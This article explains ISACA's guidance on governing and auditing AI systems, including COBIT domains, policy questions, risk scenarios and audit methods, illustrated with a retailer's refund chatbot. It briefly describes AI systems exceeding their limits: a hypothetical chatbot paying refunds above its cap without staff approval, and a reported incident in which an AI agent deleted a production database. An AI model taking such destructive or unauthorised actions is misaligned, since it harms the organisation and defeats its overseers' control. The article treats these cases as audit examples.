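# ISACA's guidance on auditing and governing AI systems

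## ISACA and its publications on AI

ISACA is an international professional association for people who audit, govern and secure information technology or manage its risks. The letters once stood for Information Systems Audit and Control Association. Seven people founded it in California in 1969 as the EDP (electronic data processing) Auditing Association (ISACA, 2019). Its headquarters are now near Chicago. It sets professional examinations, runs conferences and local chapters, and publishes COBIT, a framework for governing and managing an organisation's information and technology.

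Since 2018 ISACA has also published guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). It advises boards and managers on setting up oversight, auditors on examining an AI system, and organisations on their duties under the European Union's AI Act.

ISACA had 140,000 members in 2019. By 2026 it had more than 195,000, according to *AI governance, cyber resilience and digital trust to take centre stage*, the announcement of its European conference. ISACA's general "about" page still lists 185,000 members, 225 chapters and a presence in 188 countries. Members work in audit, risk, security and governance, and they include educators, consultants and regulators. Their employers include banks, accounting firms, governments, utilities and manufacturers.

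AI has put ISACA under some pressure to move faster. Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current*, reported from the Munich conference in October that ISACA was updating its certifications and training more quickly. It had also proposed new bylaws that would lower the quorum for member votes, set its legal home in Washington, DC, and give board members staggered three-year terms.

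ISACA's guidance on AI is voluntary. *About Our Chapter*, a page for one of its local branches, describes the association as nonprofit and independent. Its guidance binds an organisation only where a law, a contract or an employer adopts it. If a bank wrote COBIT into its audit manual, for example, its auditors would be accountable to the bank for following it. The AI Act has legal force of its own, so a company that relied on a mistaken ISACA explanation of the act would still have to comply with it.

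When ISACA launched its AI Audit Toolkit in 2024, it acknowledged in *Audit and assurance guidance for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* that auditors had no single standard framework or method for auditing AI, so its guidance does not describe an established professional practice.

### Governing, managing and auditing a chatbot

Governing AI means deciding who is accountable for it and what risk is acceptable. Managing AI means building or buying systems and running them within those decisions. Auditing AI means checking, independently of the people who run a system, whether its risk controls are sound and followed. In everyday use, "AI governance" often covers all three, which makes it hard to tell who should do what.

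*Unlocking AI's potential*, a short ISACA piece on applying COBIT to AI, uses the example of a customer-service chatbot, which can also illustrate the differences between governance and management. Suppose a retailer buys a chatbot to answer questions about orders and refunds. The board is governing when it agrees to the purchase, makes the head of customer service answerable for it, and decides that the company will tolerate some clumsy answers but very few wrongly paid refunds. The customer-service department is managing when it connects the chatbot to the order system, trains staff to take over difficult conversations, and monitors complaints.

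The retailer also needs controls, which are rules, procedures or technical measures meant to keep a risk within agreed limits. For example, the chatbot might be allowed to grant refunds of up to €100 but have to pass larger requests to staff. The law requires some controls, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine. ISACA's paper on the *EU AI Act* illustrates this duty with a customer-service chatbot.

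Many organisations divide responsibility for such controls among three lines:

- The first line runs the process. Here it is the customer-service department, which operates the chatbot and applies the refund cap every day.
- The second line sets policy and oversees the risk. The retailer's risk and compliance staff choose the €100 figure, review a monthly report of refunds and challenge the department when the numbers look odd.
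- The third line is internal audit. It reports to the board, runs nothing, and tests whether the other two lines are doing what they should.

Internal audit gives the board assurance, meaning an evidence-based conclusion on whether controls are well designed and work. ISACA built the toolkit's assessment method around these two separate questions. An auditor who reads the refund rule might notice that it caps each refund but not their total, so that a customer could collect three refunds of €90 in one conversation. The design is then faulty even if the chatbot always obeys the rule. If the auditor also samples 60 conversations in which a customer asked for more than €100, and finds that the chatbot paid in four of them without involving anyone, the control has failed in operation as well.

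The auditor reports both findings but leaves customer service and compliance to rewrite the rule, because an auditor who designed the new cap would be judging their own work at the next audit. The conclusion covers only one control over one period, though it may sound broader to a board. A clean result would not show that the chatbot gives correct advice about warranties.

Buying the chatbot from a supplier adds another difficulty, because all three lines may know little about how it works. ISACA noted this problem when it introduced its first paper on AI auditing, saying that companies preferred to outsource the technology and that knowledge of it was scattered as a result.

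### How COBIT is organised

ISACA's advice on AI relies heavily on COBIT, mostly the 2019 edition. A successor, COBIT 7, came out in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's governance framework*). COBIT 2019 has 40 objectives in five domains. ISACA explains the domains in its 2025 paper on using COBIT for AI, and the right-hand column below applies them to the retailer.

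| Code | Domain | Objectives | In the chatbot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | Evaluate, Direct and Monitor | 5 | The board sets the aim and the acceptable risk, and follows results |
| APO | Align, Plan and Organize | 14 | Managers write policy, plan for risk and budget for staff |
| BAI | Build, Acquire and Implement | 11 | The company buys, tests and introduces the chatbot |
| DSS | Deliver, Service and Support | 6 | Staff keep it running, secure and within its limits |
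| MEA | Monitor, Evaluate and Assess | 4 | The company checks performance, controls and legal compliance |

EDM is the governance domain, and the other four are management domains. A reader can therefore tell from the first three letters of a code whether a task falls to the board or to the managers under it.

In the code DSS06.05, DSS is the domain, 06 is the sixth objective in that domain, and 05 is the fifth practice under that objective. DSS06 covers controls built into business processes. Its fifth practice concerns traceability, which means being able to follow a business event back to its origin and to whoever is accountable for it. For the retailer, this would mean a record connecting each refund to the conversation that produced it and to the employee or automatic rule that approved it. Without such a record, the auditor could not have drawn the 60 conversations.

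COBIT also names seven kinds of component that an organisation's system of governance needs to meet its objectives: processes; organisational structures; information; people and skills; policies and procedures; culture and ethics; and services, infrastructure and applications. AI belongs to the last of these. ISACA complains that enterprises often develop that component and neglect the other six. The retailer would be doing this if it installed the chatbot before writing a refund rule or training staff to take over.

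Organisations do not have to give all 40 COBIT objectives equal weight. COBIT includes a "goals cascade" for choosing among them. An organisation starts with the needs of customers, owners and other stakeholders and translates them into some of 13 general enterprise goals, such as regulatory compliance. It then derives narrower technology goals and identifies the objectives that serve them. Eleven "design factors" help adjust the choice to the organisation. This flexibility is sensible because the framework has to suit both a bank and a small manufacturer. However, outsiders learn fairly little from a company's claim to follow COBIT unless the company also says which objectives it chose and why.

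### The documents, 2018–2026

ISACA provides most of its AI guidance for free. The papers on its *White Papers* page, which listed 94 in May 2026, are free, while non-members generally have to pay for the toolkits.

ISACA's first AI papers were for auditors. It published *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* in 2018 and a free two-part guide to machine learning, the technique of training software on data instead of writing its rules by hand, in October 2022. ISACA addressed a wider readership after generative AI, which produces text and images, reached the public. It presented the 2023 edition of *The Promise and Peril of the AI Revolution* as a paper for business leaders deciding whether and how to adopt AI. Three more publications came in 2024, including a paper on the AI Act for practitioners whose enterprises had to comply (ISACA, 2024) and the *Artificial Intelligence Governance Brief*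 (ISACA, 2024), which contained a questionnaire for organisations to assess themselves. In *AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供* (2025), a Japanese note on AI governance resources, ISACA's Tokyo chapter described the brief as a useful starting point for companies at an early stage with AI.

ISACA released the COBIT paper for free in May 2025. It is the only paper on AI among the four that ISACA lists for that year.

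| Date | Document | Intended reader | Purpose | Price or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* | IT auditors | Preparation for a first audit of AI | Free |
| October 2022 | *Audit Practitioner's Guide to Machine Learning*, Parts 1 and 2 | IT auditors | Part 1: stages of building a system, with their risks. Part 2: data law and compliance | Free |
| September 2023, updated March 2026 | *The Promise and Peril of the AI Revolution* | Business leaders; risk professionals | Managing the risks of adopting AI | Free |
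| 2024 | AI Audit Toolkit | IT auditors | Library of AI controls, with a method for assessing them | At launch US$49 for members, US$99 for others; by July 2026 US$25 and US$49 |
| 2024, since revised | *Understanding the EU AI Act* | Practitioners in affected enterprises | The act's scope, risk classes and main duties | Free |
| 15 November 2024 | *Artificial Intelligence Governance Brief* | Organisations new to AI | Introduction and self-assessment | Free after login or a form |
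| May 2025 | *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance* | Boards, executives and IT governance staff | Applying COBIT to AI | Free |
| By April 2026 | AI Impact Assessment Tool | Enterprises with AI projects | A score for ethical impact across 14 dimensions | Free for members; US$49 for others |
| May–September 2026 | Three *ISACA Journal* articles on AI agents | ISACA members | Governance, control gaps and security | Members only |

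ISACA's download page for *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* has no publication date and still states that AI has no specific regulations or standards. That was a fair description in 2018, but it has been wrong at least since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the page gives newcomers little warning that it is out of date. ISACA's paper on the AI Act dates from 2024, but its current text cites a poll from 2026, so someone has revised it since. Two auditors who cite "the 2024 paper" may therefore have read different versions.

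Non-members can now buy the AI Audit Toolkit from the ISACA store at the price members paid when it launched. In April, ISACA (2026) sent members offers that included the assessment tool and the updated *Promise and Peril*.

The newest subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software and accounts that people let them use, such as a refund chatbot with access to the payment system. ISACA added agents to *The Promise and Peril of the AI Revolution* in the 2026 update, along with generative AI and the encryption needed against future quantum computers. The *ISACA Journal*, the association's magazine, has since published three articles devoted to agents. *Future-Ready* (Koriat, 2026) offers a framework for governing them. *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) starts from the controls that companies probably already have, such as human approval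 for high-impact actions and logs of what an agent did. *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI* (Pironti, 2026) opens with an incident in April 2026 in which an agent deleted an organisation's entire production database. Only members can read the articles in full, so the public gets noticeably less of ISACA's advice on agents than on older kinds of AI.

### What ISACA sells

ISACA also sells AI courses and certifications, so it benefits when employers want more AI auditors. Its Dublin company, ISACA Europe, describes its business in its 2024 accounts as providing knowledge, certifications, advocacy and education.

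ISACA introduced two AI certifications in 2025, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) and Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM), and added a third, Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), in April 2026. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that a fourth, on AI governance, is expected in early 2027. Candidates for AAIR must already hold one of 25 other certifications, several of them ISACA's own, so ISACA can also sell AAIR to existing customers.

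Preparing for and taking the audit certification exam costs an individual at least £1,000 through ISACA London Chapter's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)* programme, with the self-study package at £550 to £650 and the exam voucher at £450. In early summer 2026, ISACA (2026) offered members half off the non-member price of online AI training and digital exam preparation. The sale covered nearly 30 products, according to an ISACA email reproduced in SQLServerCentral's post *ISACA AI Material/Exam Prep Discount (May 18*.

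ISACA often combines guidance with sales material. In 2025 it recommended seven AI resources to auditors, introducing them with a poll in which 70% of audit professionals expected to need more AI skills within a year to advance or even to keep their jobs. Six of the resources were products (the toolkit, a book, three courses and the AAIA certification), and the seventh was a set of blog posts. In May 2026 ISACA announced that only 11% of respondents strongly agreed that organisations were paying enough attention to ethical standards in AI, then went on to advertise its courses and credentials.

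For its 2026 poll, ISACA surveyed more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related work. ISACA trains and certifies people in these occupations, and they have their own reasons to think that companies need more of what they do. The poll is decent evidence of opinion within the profession, but much weaker evidence of how well companies in general control their AI, or of whether a certified AI auditor would help.

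ISACA's commercial interest matters less for its practical advice, because readers can judge that advice without trusting ISACA. For example, they can work out for themselves whether a €100 cap with a gap in it would stop a chatbot from overpaying.

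## What ISACA tells boards and managers to do

Across several documents, ISACA advises boards and managers to find the AI their organisation already uses, decide who is accountable for it, assess the risks, write rules for staff, and then monitor what happens.

*The Promise and Peril of the AI Revolution* briefly covers most of ISACA's advice to boards and managers. Its eight practices are to verify what AI produces, write an acceptable-use policy, appoint an AI lead, analyse costs, adapt the cybersecurity programme, require audits and traceability, adopt a set of AI ethics, and help people adapt to changes in work and society. The 2025 COBIT paper gives more detail on who should do what.

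### Finding the AI already in use

ISACA advises business leaders to assume that people in their organisation already use AI, both in *When Corporate Wisdom Meets Artificial Intelligence* (the 2023 text of *The Promise and Peril*) and in the 2026 update. The assumption is probably safe. In ISACA's *Digital Trust Pros Say Increased AI Skills and Knowledge Needed to Advance* (2025), 81% of poll respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, with or without permission. The figure was 90% the next year (ISACA, 2026).

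ISACA suggests finding out where staff use AI through firewall controls, application controls and tools that make AI use visible. These would reveal a public chatbot on an office computer but probably not one on an employee's own phone. ISACA also recommends surveys and interviews for identifying risks. These could also reveal private use, as long as staff do not expect to be punished for answering honestly.

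An organization can end up using AI that nobody chose. In the COBIT paper, ISACA warns that commercial software and search engines contain AI features, and that suppliers keep adding more through updates. The retailer from the earlier example might buy a help-desk program with no AI in it and discover a year later that it drafts replies to customers. A list of AI systems therefore needs regular checks. Neither paper includes a template for such a list. A useful entry would probably give the tool, its purpose, the data it receives, the person who approved it and the date of the last check.

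ISACA advises against ignoring AI or banning it completely, because competitors and some employees may benefit from it anyway. To support this, it tells a story in which a company uses AI to design and launch a product within two weeks and ruins another company. Both companies are invented, so the story isn't evidence that cautious companies fail. Samsung, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon had already restricted generative AI at work, and ISACA concedes that such restrictions made sense at the time.

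### Deciding who answers for it

ISACA considers unclear ownership inside organisations the most critical gap in AI governance. In its poll (ISACA, 2026), 28% of respondents said the board or executives would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, and 13% named the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know.

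*The Promise and Peril* recommends an AI lead, who could be an analyst or project manager, to follow developments in AI, keep a plan, and record mistakes and wasted spending. The lead works with colleagues from cybersecurity, privacy, legal, procurement, risk and audit. The example company in ISACA's COBIT paper, a retailer, instead has a board-level steering committee and a RACI chart, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each decision. When the retailer releases a new version of its chatbot, IT managers might do the work, the head of customer service might be accountable for it, the privacy officer might advise, and internal audit might only be notified.

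An organisation can have both a lead and a committee, but neither should replace a named senior owner. An analyst has too little authority to answer for a system that a department head bought, and members of a committee can each assume that someone else is accountable. Auditors on the committee can point out weaknesses in a proposed rule but should leave its approval to others so that they stay independent.

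The board needs enough knowledge to question managers. In the 2026 poll, only 38% of respondents were confident that their board understood AI risks and was acting against them. Commenting on the results in ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what’s really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026), chief privacy officer Ulrika Dellrud argues that directors must become AI-literate and actively oversee the risks.

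A board new to the subject could begin with ISACA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Brief*. In it, ISACA asks whether an organisation is prepared to use AI, whether it can govern that use, and whether its governance supports its strategy and creates value. The standards committee of ISACA's Tokyo chapter reviewed the Brief in 2025 and found the questions useful for starting a discussion within a company. The committee also found the structure and wording inconsistent, and wanted more concrete processes and cases, including in the passages on COBIT. A board could therefore use the Brief to identify gaps in its governance, such as a chatbot that nobody is responsible for, but would need other help to decide what the person responsible should do.

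### Assessing the risks

ISACA divides risk management into three steps: identify the risks, decide how much risk the organisation will accept, and monitor and manage what remains. For the first step, *The Promise and Peril* lists ten kinds of risk.

- Leakage and invalidation of intellectual property: Samsung employees accidentally disclosed company information through ChatGPT.
- Invalid ownership: the US Copyright Office has refused copyright for some AI-generated images, so a company may not own what it publishes.
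- Weak internal permissions: employees have asked internal tools for their colleagues' salaries and received them.
- Data integrity: AI produces false statements that sound confident.
- Cybersecurity and resilience: criminals use AI to write malware and persuasive phishing emails.
- Intended and unintended use: people find ways around a tool's safety limits.
- Liability: it may be unclear who must pay when a chatbot causes harm.
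- Societal risk: AI can spread disinformation and displace workers.
- Skill gaps: IT staff may lack the training to defend against AI-assisted attacks.
- Overreaction: a company may panic and overspend on security, or trust AI output too much.

The list mixes harms with their causes. A skill gap, for example, harms a company only when it leads to something else, such as a successful attack. The list works better as a set of prompts for a meeting than as a finished risk register.

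The COBIT paper has a more orderly scheme, with five categories and two example scenarios in each. The Tokyo committee singled it out as useful in practice.

| Category | ISACA's example scenarios |
|---|---|
| Ethical usage | A system amplifies bias in its training data; it acts in harmful ways its developers did not expect |
| Policy and governance | Nobody is accountable for an error; a system breaks rules in another country |
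| Technology and infrastructure | A model makes wrong predictions; attackers manipulate its inputs |
| Operational and organisational | Employees trust flawed output; the company buys fashionable AI that solves no business problem |
| Emerging and strategic | Generative AI produces harmful content; a court ruling limits how the company can use AI |

The organisation then rates each scenario by its likelihood and impact, given its existing controls. For example, suppose 40 customers a month each use the gap in the retailer's refund cap to obtain three unjustified refunds of €90. The retailer loses 40 × 3 × €90 = €10,800 a month. A second cap of €100 per customer per month would limit the loss from the same 40 people to €4,000. The board could then decide whether to accept that loss or pay staff to approve more refunds. ISACA recommends documenting the accepted level of risk and sharing it,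 so that everyone on the team knows the limits.

ISACA's cost analysis also belongs at this stage, because controls cost money. ISACA advises organisations to count the cost of security as well as the price of the tool, and to compare buying with building. It cites Alpaca, a model that Stanford students produced for $600, to show that building can be cheap, but the example is misleading because the students adapted a model that Meta had already paid to train. The retailer should also count the cost of retraining customer-service staff whose work changes, since ISACA's last practice encourages employers to help displaced workers move into other jobs.

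### Writing the acceptable-use policy

An acceptable-use policy sets out which AI tools staff may use, for what, and with which data. In its 2023 considerations for such a policy, ISACA distinguishes the policy, which states what the organisation requires and why, from a standard, which contains the detailed rules.

ISACA recommends that an organisation prepare before drafting an AI policy. It should establish how it intends to use generative AI, research the law, assess the risks and choose between public and private AI platforms. It should also look for overlapping policies, since a privacy policy may already contain half of what it needs. Legal, technical, risk, communications and business staff should all take part. The organisation must also decide who owns the policy, who updates it, who audits the AI and who ensures compliance.

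ISACA then poses questions for the policy itself. They fall roughly into five groups:

- Scope and conduct: Whom does the policy affect? What are the duties of managers, employees and IT? Which uses are acceptable, and which are not?
- Data and security: Are the systems secure? What data may staff enter, and must they remove personal details first?
- Output: Who checks AI-generated content? Must staff disclose it? When should they not rely on it alone?
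- Law and ethics: Which laws and ethical principles apply, and how does the policy connect with existing ones?
- Upkeep: Who grants exceptions, investigates violations and reviews the policy?

These are good questions, but ISACA leaves most of the answers to the organisation. It sensibly suggests a review at least once a year. But its suggestion that violators may face "stunted career growth" is a poor model for a disciplinary rule, because an employee could not tell what the penalty was or when it would end.

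ISACA's library of 15 policy templates, which includes one for AI, is free for members and costs $49 for others. Each template covers the policy's purpose and owner, who must comply, the main roles, the consequences of noncompliance, and a timetable for review and approval. Non-members who want only an AI policy can get ISACA's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy Template* (2025) for free by completing a form.

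The following clauses are illustrations for the retailer, based on ISACA's questions. They are not ISACA's wording.

1. *Data.* Staff may enter company information only into AI tools on the approved list, and only the kinds of information that the list permits for each tool. Nobody may enter customers' names, addresses or payment details into a public AI tool.
2. *Checking and disclosure.* Anyone who publishes text produced with AI must first check its facts and prices against company records, and remains responsible for it. Articles and images produced mainly with AI must carry a notice saying so.
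3. *Exceptions.* An employee who needs an unlisted tool must apply to the AI lead, stating the purpose, the data and an end date. The AI lead consults the privacy officer and decides within five working days. No exception lasts longer than 90 days.

The exceptions clause would be the easiest to audit, since every application leaves a dated record. Disclosure is harder to audit because staff may have reasons to hide their use of AI. ISACA gives the example of a designer who quotes 15 hours for a project and finishes it in one hour with AI. In the 2026 poll, only 18% of respondents said their organisation required disclosure of AI-assisted work and enforced the rule. Another 20% said their organisation had a rule but didn't enforce it consistently, and 32% said it had no rule.

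Formal AI policies have become more common, according to ISACA's annual polls.

| Poll | Respondents | Kind of policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 2,300 | Formal, comprehensive policy on generative AI | 10% |
| 2024 | 3,270 | AI policy | 15% |
| 2025 | 3,029 | Formal, comprehensive AI policy | 28% |
| 2026 | More than 3,400 | Formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |

The 2023 sample size comes from ISACA's *Business and IT Professionals Are Worried About the Exploitation of Generative AI*, and the 2024 results come from ISACA's *The AI Reality*. ISACA (2023) also found that more than a quarter of organisations had no policy and no plan for one. By 2026, 30% had a limited policy and 25% still had no active policy.

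The rise is large enough to be believable, but the percentages are rough. The 2023 question, reported in ISACA's *Generative AI Training, Formal Policies in Short Supply for Most Organizations*, covered only generative AI, while the later figures refer to AI in general. The respondents are individuals, so several may work for the same employer, and each judges what counts as "comprehensive". ISACA's announcement of the 2026 results gives no response rate. Above all, the polls did not compare organisations that followed ISACA's guidance with others. The results suggest that many organisations need a policy, but they do not show that ISACA's questions or template produce a good one.

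### Monitoring AI and stopping it

The first of ISACA's eight practices is "trust but verify". ISACA argues that people stop checking a calculator because it is always right, and may wrongly come to treat AI the same way. It therefore wants organisations to validate all AI output, which it admits could be burdensome. A retailer whose chatbot holds thousands of conversations a day could not do this by hand, but it could check every refund above the cap and a random sample of the other conversations. ISACA recommends that a human make the final decision when it can change a person's life, such as one about medical treatment or imprisonment.

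After an error, audits and traceability help people work out what happened. ISACA wants organisations to know where a tool's data came from, whether anyone altered it and how the tool reached its decision. The AI Audit Toolkit provides detailed tests for auditors. ISACA also advises managers to limit what each employee can get through an AI tool. For example, an HR manager might be able to ask about salaries, while only the company's lawyer could ask about open personnel cases.

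When ISACA announced the March 2026 update of *The Promise and Peril*, it recommended continuous risk assessment, clear accountability, ethical guardrails and security by design, but gave no specific control for AI agents. The 2023 advice to verify output suits a chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read. An agent may do damage before anyone checks its work, as in the deletion of a production database that Pironti describes, so managers would have to decide which actions need approval beforehand. In the 2026 poll, 36% of respondents said humans approved most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% said humans reviewed selected actions afterwards, and 11% said humans stepped in only after an alert.

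ISACA tells managers that today's decisions about how long to keep data affect its security later, because future quantum computers pose a threat to encryption. The retailer could reduce this risk by deleting chatbot conversations it no longer needs.

In a 2026 ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. The 56% reflects what individual respondents knew, and a privacy officer may have no reason to know how fast the operations team can act. It is more telling that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly (ISACA, 2026).

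Tamim Ahmed, a cybersecurity specialist writing about this result on ISACA's blog, argues that organisations need clear ownership, authority to decide, fallback options and tested procedures as well as a written policy. The retailer could add a short clause to its policy letting the duty manager switch off the chatbot's access to refunds without asking anyone. The clause would also have staff take over the waiting customers and require a timed rehearsal twice a year.

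### Using COBIT through a system's life

In the COBIT paper, ISACA matches each of the framework's five domains to a stage in an AI system's life. It then applies COBIT to an invented e-commerce company that wants an AI customer-service system. The table combines the matched stages with this example and includes every COBIT code ISACA gives in the case.

| Stage | Domain | Main task | Codes in the e-commerce case |
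|---|---|---|---|
| Design | EDM | Check that the system fits the organisation's strategy | EDM05.01: steering committee |
| Development | APO | Set policies on data, security and compliance; plan resources | APO03: cloud infrastructure; APO04.04: staff training |
| Deployment | BAI | Test the system and introduce it without disruption | BAI03.06: tests for accuracy and bias; BAI04: capacity to grow |
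| Operations | DSS | Keep the service secure and running | None |
| Monitoring | MEA | Measure performance and compliance | MEA04.06: regular audits of training data |

The match gives managers a starting point at each stage, and ISACA says it also helps those who buy AI instead of building it. The match is only approximate. For example, the board's work in EDM continues after the design stage because the board has to monitor results for as long as the system runs.

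The e-commerce company chooses its objectives through the goals cascade. Its stakeholders want faster answers, lower costs and compliance with privacy law, and from these needs the company derives technology goals such as reliability and data security. The steering committee includes IT managers, compliance and privacy officers, customer-service leaders and data scientists. The company retrains the model regularly, logs all AI-driven customer interactions and teaches employees about the system's effects on customers.

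The committee's code, EDM05, concerns stakeholder engagement. EDM01, which ISACA names elsewhere in the paper as the objective for assigning AI oversight, seems a better fit. The logging rule has no code, although DSS06.05, on traceability, would suit it well. The case shows how to connect a project with COBIT, but ISACA gives no budget or results and does not say how accurate the chatbot must be before customers use it.

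ISACA also describes the AI Risk Management Framework too narrowly, presenting it as focused on cyber risk. The framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, and ISACA cites it for these principles later in the paper. A manager who relied on the first description might give the framework to the security team and assign nobody to check whether the chatbot treats customers fairly.

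The Tokyo committee thought the e-commerce case connected theory with practice well, but found parts of the paper abstract because COBIT applies to information technology in general. It asked for more specific goals and examples at each stage. ISACA partly concedes this in the paper, saying that fitting AI risks such as bias into COBIT may require "significant customization". The warning is fair, but ISACA leaves that customization, the hardest work, to the reader. A large bank may have staff who can adapt COBIT's 40 objectives, while a small retailer might do better to start with the risk scenarios and a short policy.

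Most published opinions of this guidance come from within ISACA. The Tokyo committee belongs to the association, and *Balancing the Risks and Rewards of AI*, which recommends *The Promise and Peril* as a good starting point, is a post on ISACA's blog. The committee's criticisms are more informative than the post's recommendation, since committee members had little reason to invent faults. Outside ISACA, Stefani's (2025) doctoral thesis from São Paulo, *Assessment of the Relationship Between Information Technology Governance and Artificial Intelligence Governance*, addresses the expansion of COBIT 2019 for AI.

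ISACA wrote the 2025 paper for COBIT 2019, and COBIT 7 has since added material on AI. Pogorelec reports that the new edition adds AI risk scenarios to the design factor on risk, covers AI in its implementation methods, and includes AI examples among common technology problems. COBIT 7 also has two new design factors, on organisational health and on strategies for managing information and data, and its design process has three steps instead of four. These changes mainly help an organisation choose and adapt its objectives. A company starting now should use COBIT 7 to choose its objectives, and check any objective code it takes from the 2025 paper against the new edition.

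## How ISACA tells auditors to examine an AI system

Once managers have rules for AI, internal auditors can check whether the rules are sound and whether people follow them. ISACA published a basic procedure for this in 2018. It has since added a guide to machine learning, the AI Audit Toolkit and a new edition of its general audit framework.

### The 2018 procedure

Under the procedure in ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the auditor first defines the audit's scope and objectives and considers what could go wrong. The auditor then draws up a risk and control matrix, a table that lists each risk beside its controls, using COBIT as a source of ideas. Finally, the auditor tests evidence, such as transaction records, to check that the controls work.

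ISACA gives four examples of risks: IT plans do not match business needs, IT plans conflict with what the organisation expects, managers translate strategy badly into short-term plans, and nobody is accountable for the IT processes behind the AI. All four could appear in an audit of a new payroll system, so the auditor has to add the risks that come with AI itself, such as false answers.

The paper highlights three COBIT objectives: EDM01 on governance, APO02 on strategy and APO04 on innovation. It discusses DSS06.05, the practice on traceability, in more detail. This selection made sense in 2018, when ISACA believed most enterprises had not begun to think about AI. It suits a company still planning its first AI project better than one already using a chatbot to issue refunds.

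In the 2018 paper, the code APO04.04 means assessing the potential of new technologies, but ISACA's 2025 e-commerce case uses it for staff training. The 2018 paper takes its wording from COBIT 2019, so the 2025 label is probably a mistake.

For the retailer's chatbot, a short matrix might look like this. The risks and controls are illustrations.

| Risk | Control | COBIT reference | Evidence to test |
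|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for the chatbot's mistakes | The head of customer service reports to the board every quarter | EDM01.03, monitoring governance | Board minutes |
| The supplier changes the model without warning | The contract requires 30 days' notice | APO10, managing vendors | Contract and past notices |
| Staff cannot reconstruct a refund decision | The system records the inputs to each decision | DSS06.05, traceability | Refund log |
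| The chatbot misapplies the refund rules | A specialist tests each new version | BAI03, building solutions | Test reports |

### Should auditors examine the model?

ISACA's central advice in the paper is to "focus on controls and governance, not algorithms". It says IT auditors should examine how the organisation governs AI and how the systems fit together. ISACA leaves auditing the algorithms to model specialists, although it thinks a basic understanding of the algorithms would help IT auditors. Auditors often worry that machine learning is a "black box", meaning that people cannot easily see why it produced a result, but ISACA considers this mainly a problem for the specialists.

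The paper compares AI with cloud computing. When auditors first reviewed cloud services, they checked the controls around the technology. They probably did not test whether layer 5 of the OSI model of network communication, which manages sessions between programs, worked properly. ISACA still makes this comparison on the paper's download page.

In an article recommending the paper, ISACA suggested that auditors may even do better without detailed knowledge of how AI works, because they can concentrate on whether it makes sense for the enterprise. This has some merit, since an auditor with a broad view might notice that a simple online form would handle refunds more reliably than a chatbot. However, an auditor who knows nothing about models cannot tell whether a specialist tested one properly.

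The cloud comparison also has a weakness. Many companies use the same network software, so a serious fault is likely to be found quickly. But a chatbot can get one retailer's refund rules wrong without any technical fault. The retailer could be using a failing model even if it has a named owner for the model, an approved policy and complete minutes.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes a similar objection to several well-known frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It argues that they mainly govern whether risk management happens, not what tests reveal about the model. The paper does not name COBIT, but the objection applies to an audit that uses COBIT as ISACA recommends. The paper promotes its own taxonomy as a better basis for audits, which creates an interest in stressing this gap, but the gap is real.

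*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines the problem in audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA evidence. It warns of "audit washing", in which an audit makes an inadequate system seem credible. It also cites studies that found an audit could meet the requirements of New York City's law on automated hiring tools without fully assessing bias. These cases show why an auditor should not treat compliance with a standard as proof that a system works, though they do not involve ISACA's guidance.

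ISACA has a reasonable defence, because it claims only that auditors can provide "some assurance" by looking at governance, and it expects specialists to examine the algorithms. Governance audits can also find faults that model tests miss. For example, testing the chatbot's accuracy would not reveal that nobody on the night shift has authority to switch it off. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the EU AI Act mandates the broad kind of audit, which covers an organisation's governance and processes, although the act also includes technical requirements.

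Dividing the work therefore makes sense, as long as someone does the specialist's part. ISACA says little in the 2018 paper about what the specialist should test, or what to do if the organisation has no specialist. The retailer's auditor should ask for the latest accuracy test and check who ran it, which conversations it used and what the result was. If nobody has tested the chatbot, the auditor should report that as a finding.

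ISACA's procedure says that during testing, the auditor should ask whether the AI's decision seems appropriate given its inputs and purpose. For a refund, an auditor can do this by comparing the order with the refund rules, without knowing how the model works. In *The Machine Learning Audit*, a 2018 *ISACA Journal* article, Clark suggested that auditors could also evaluate a model with tools such as LIME, which estimates how much each input influenced a particular prediction. Clark warned that such tools explain the model but not the risks in the whole process.

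### What the 2022 guide added

ISACA's two-part *Audit Practitioner's Guide to Machine Learning* gave auditors more areas to examine. Part 1 covers six stages in building and using a model. The table applies them, with illustrative questions, to a model that predicts which refund claims are fraudulent.

| Stage | What happens | A question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | The company decides who may use which data | Who approved the use of customers' refund histories? |
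| Data engineering | Staff collect and clean the data | Did they delete any group of customers by mistake? |
| Feature engineering | Staff choose and prepare the facts the model will use | Does a postcode stand in for ethnicity? |
| Model training | Software finds patterns in the data | Can staff say which data and settings they used? |
| Model evaluation | Staff test the model | Did they use claims that the model had not seen before? |
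| Deployment and prediction | The model judges new claims | Does anyone check whether its accuracy falls? |

At these stages, the auditor examines the model much more closely than when reviewing the planning risks in the 2018 paper. A company with an excellent AI strategy could still test its model on the same claims it used for training, which would make the model seem to perform better than it does.

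Part 2, on data law, covers who is accountable and whether the company uses personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, collects no more than it needs, keeps the data secure and respects consumers' right to know. Robin Lyons, who worked on IT audit practice at ISACA, said a background in machine learning would help auditors evaluate risks and give managers practical steps for reducing them.

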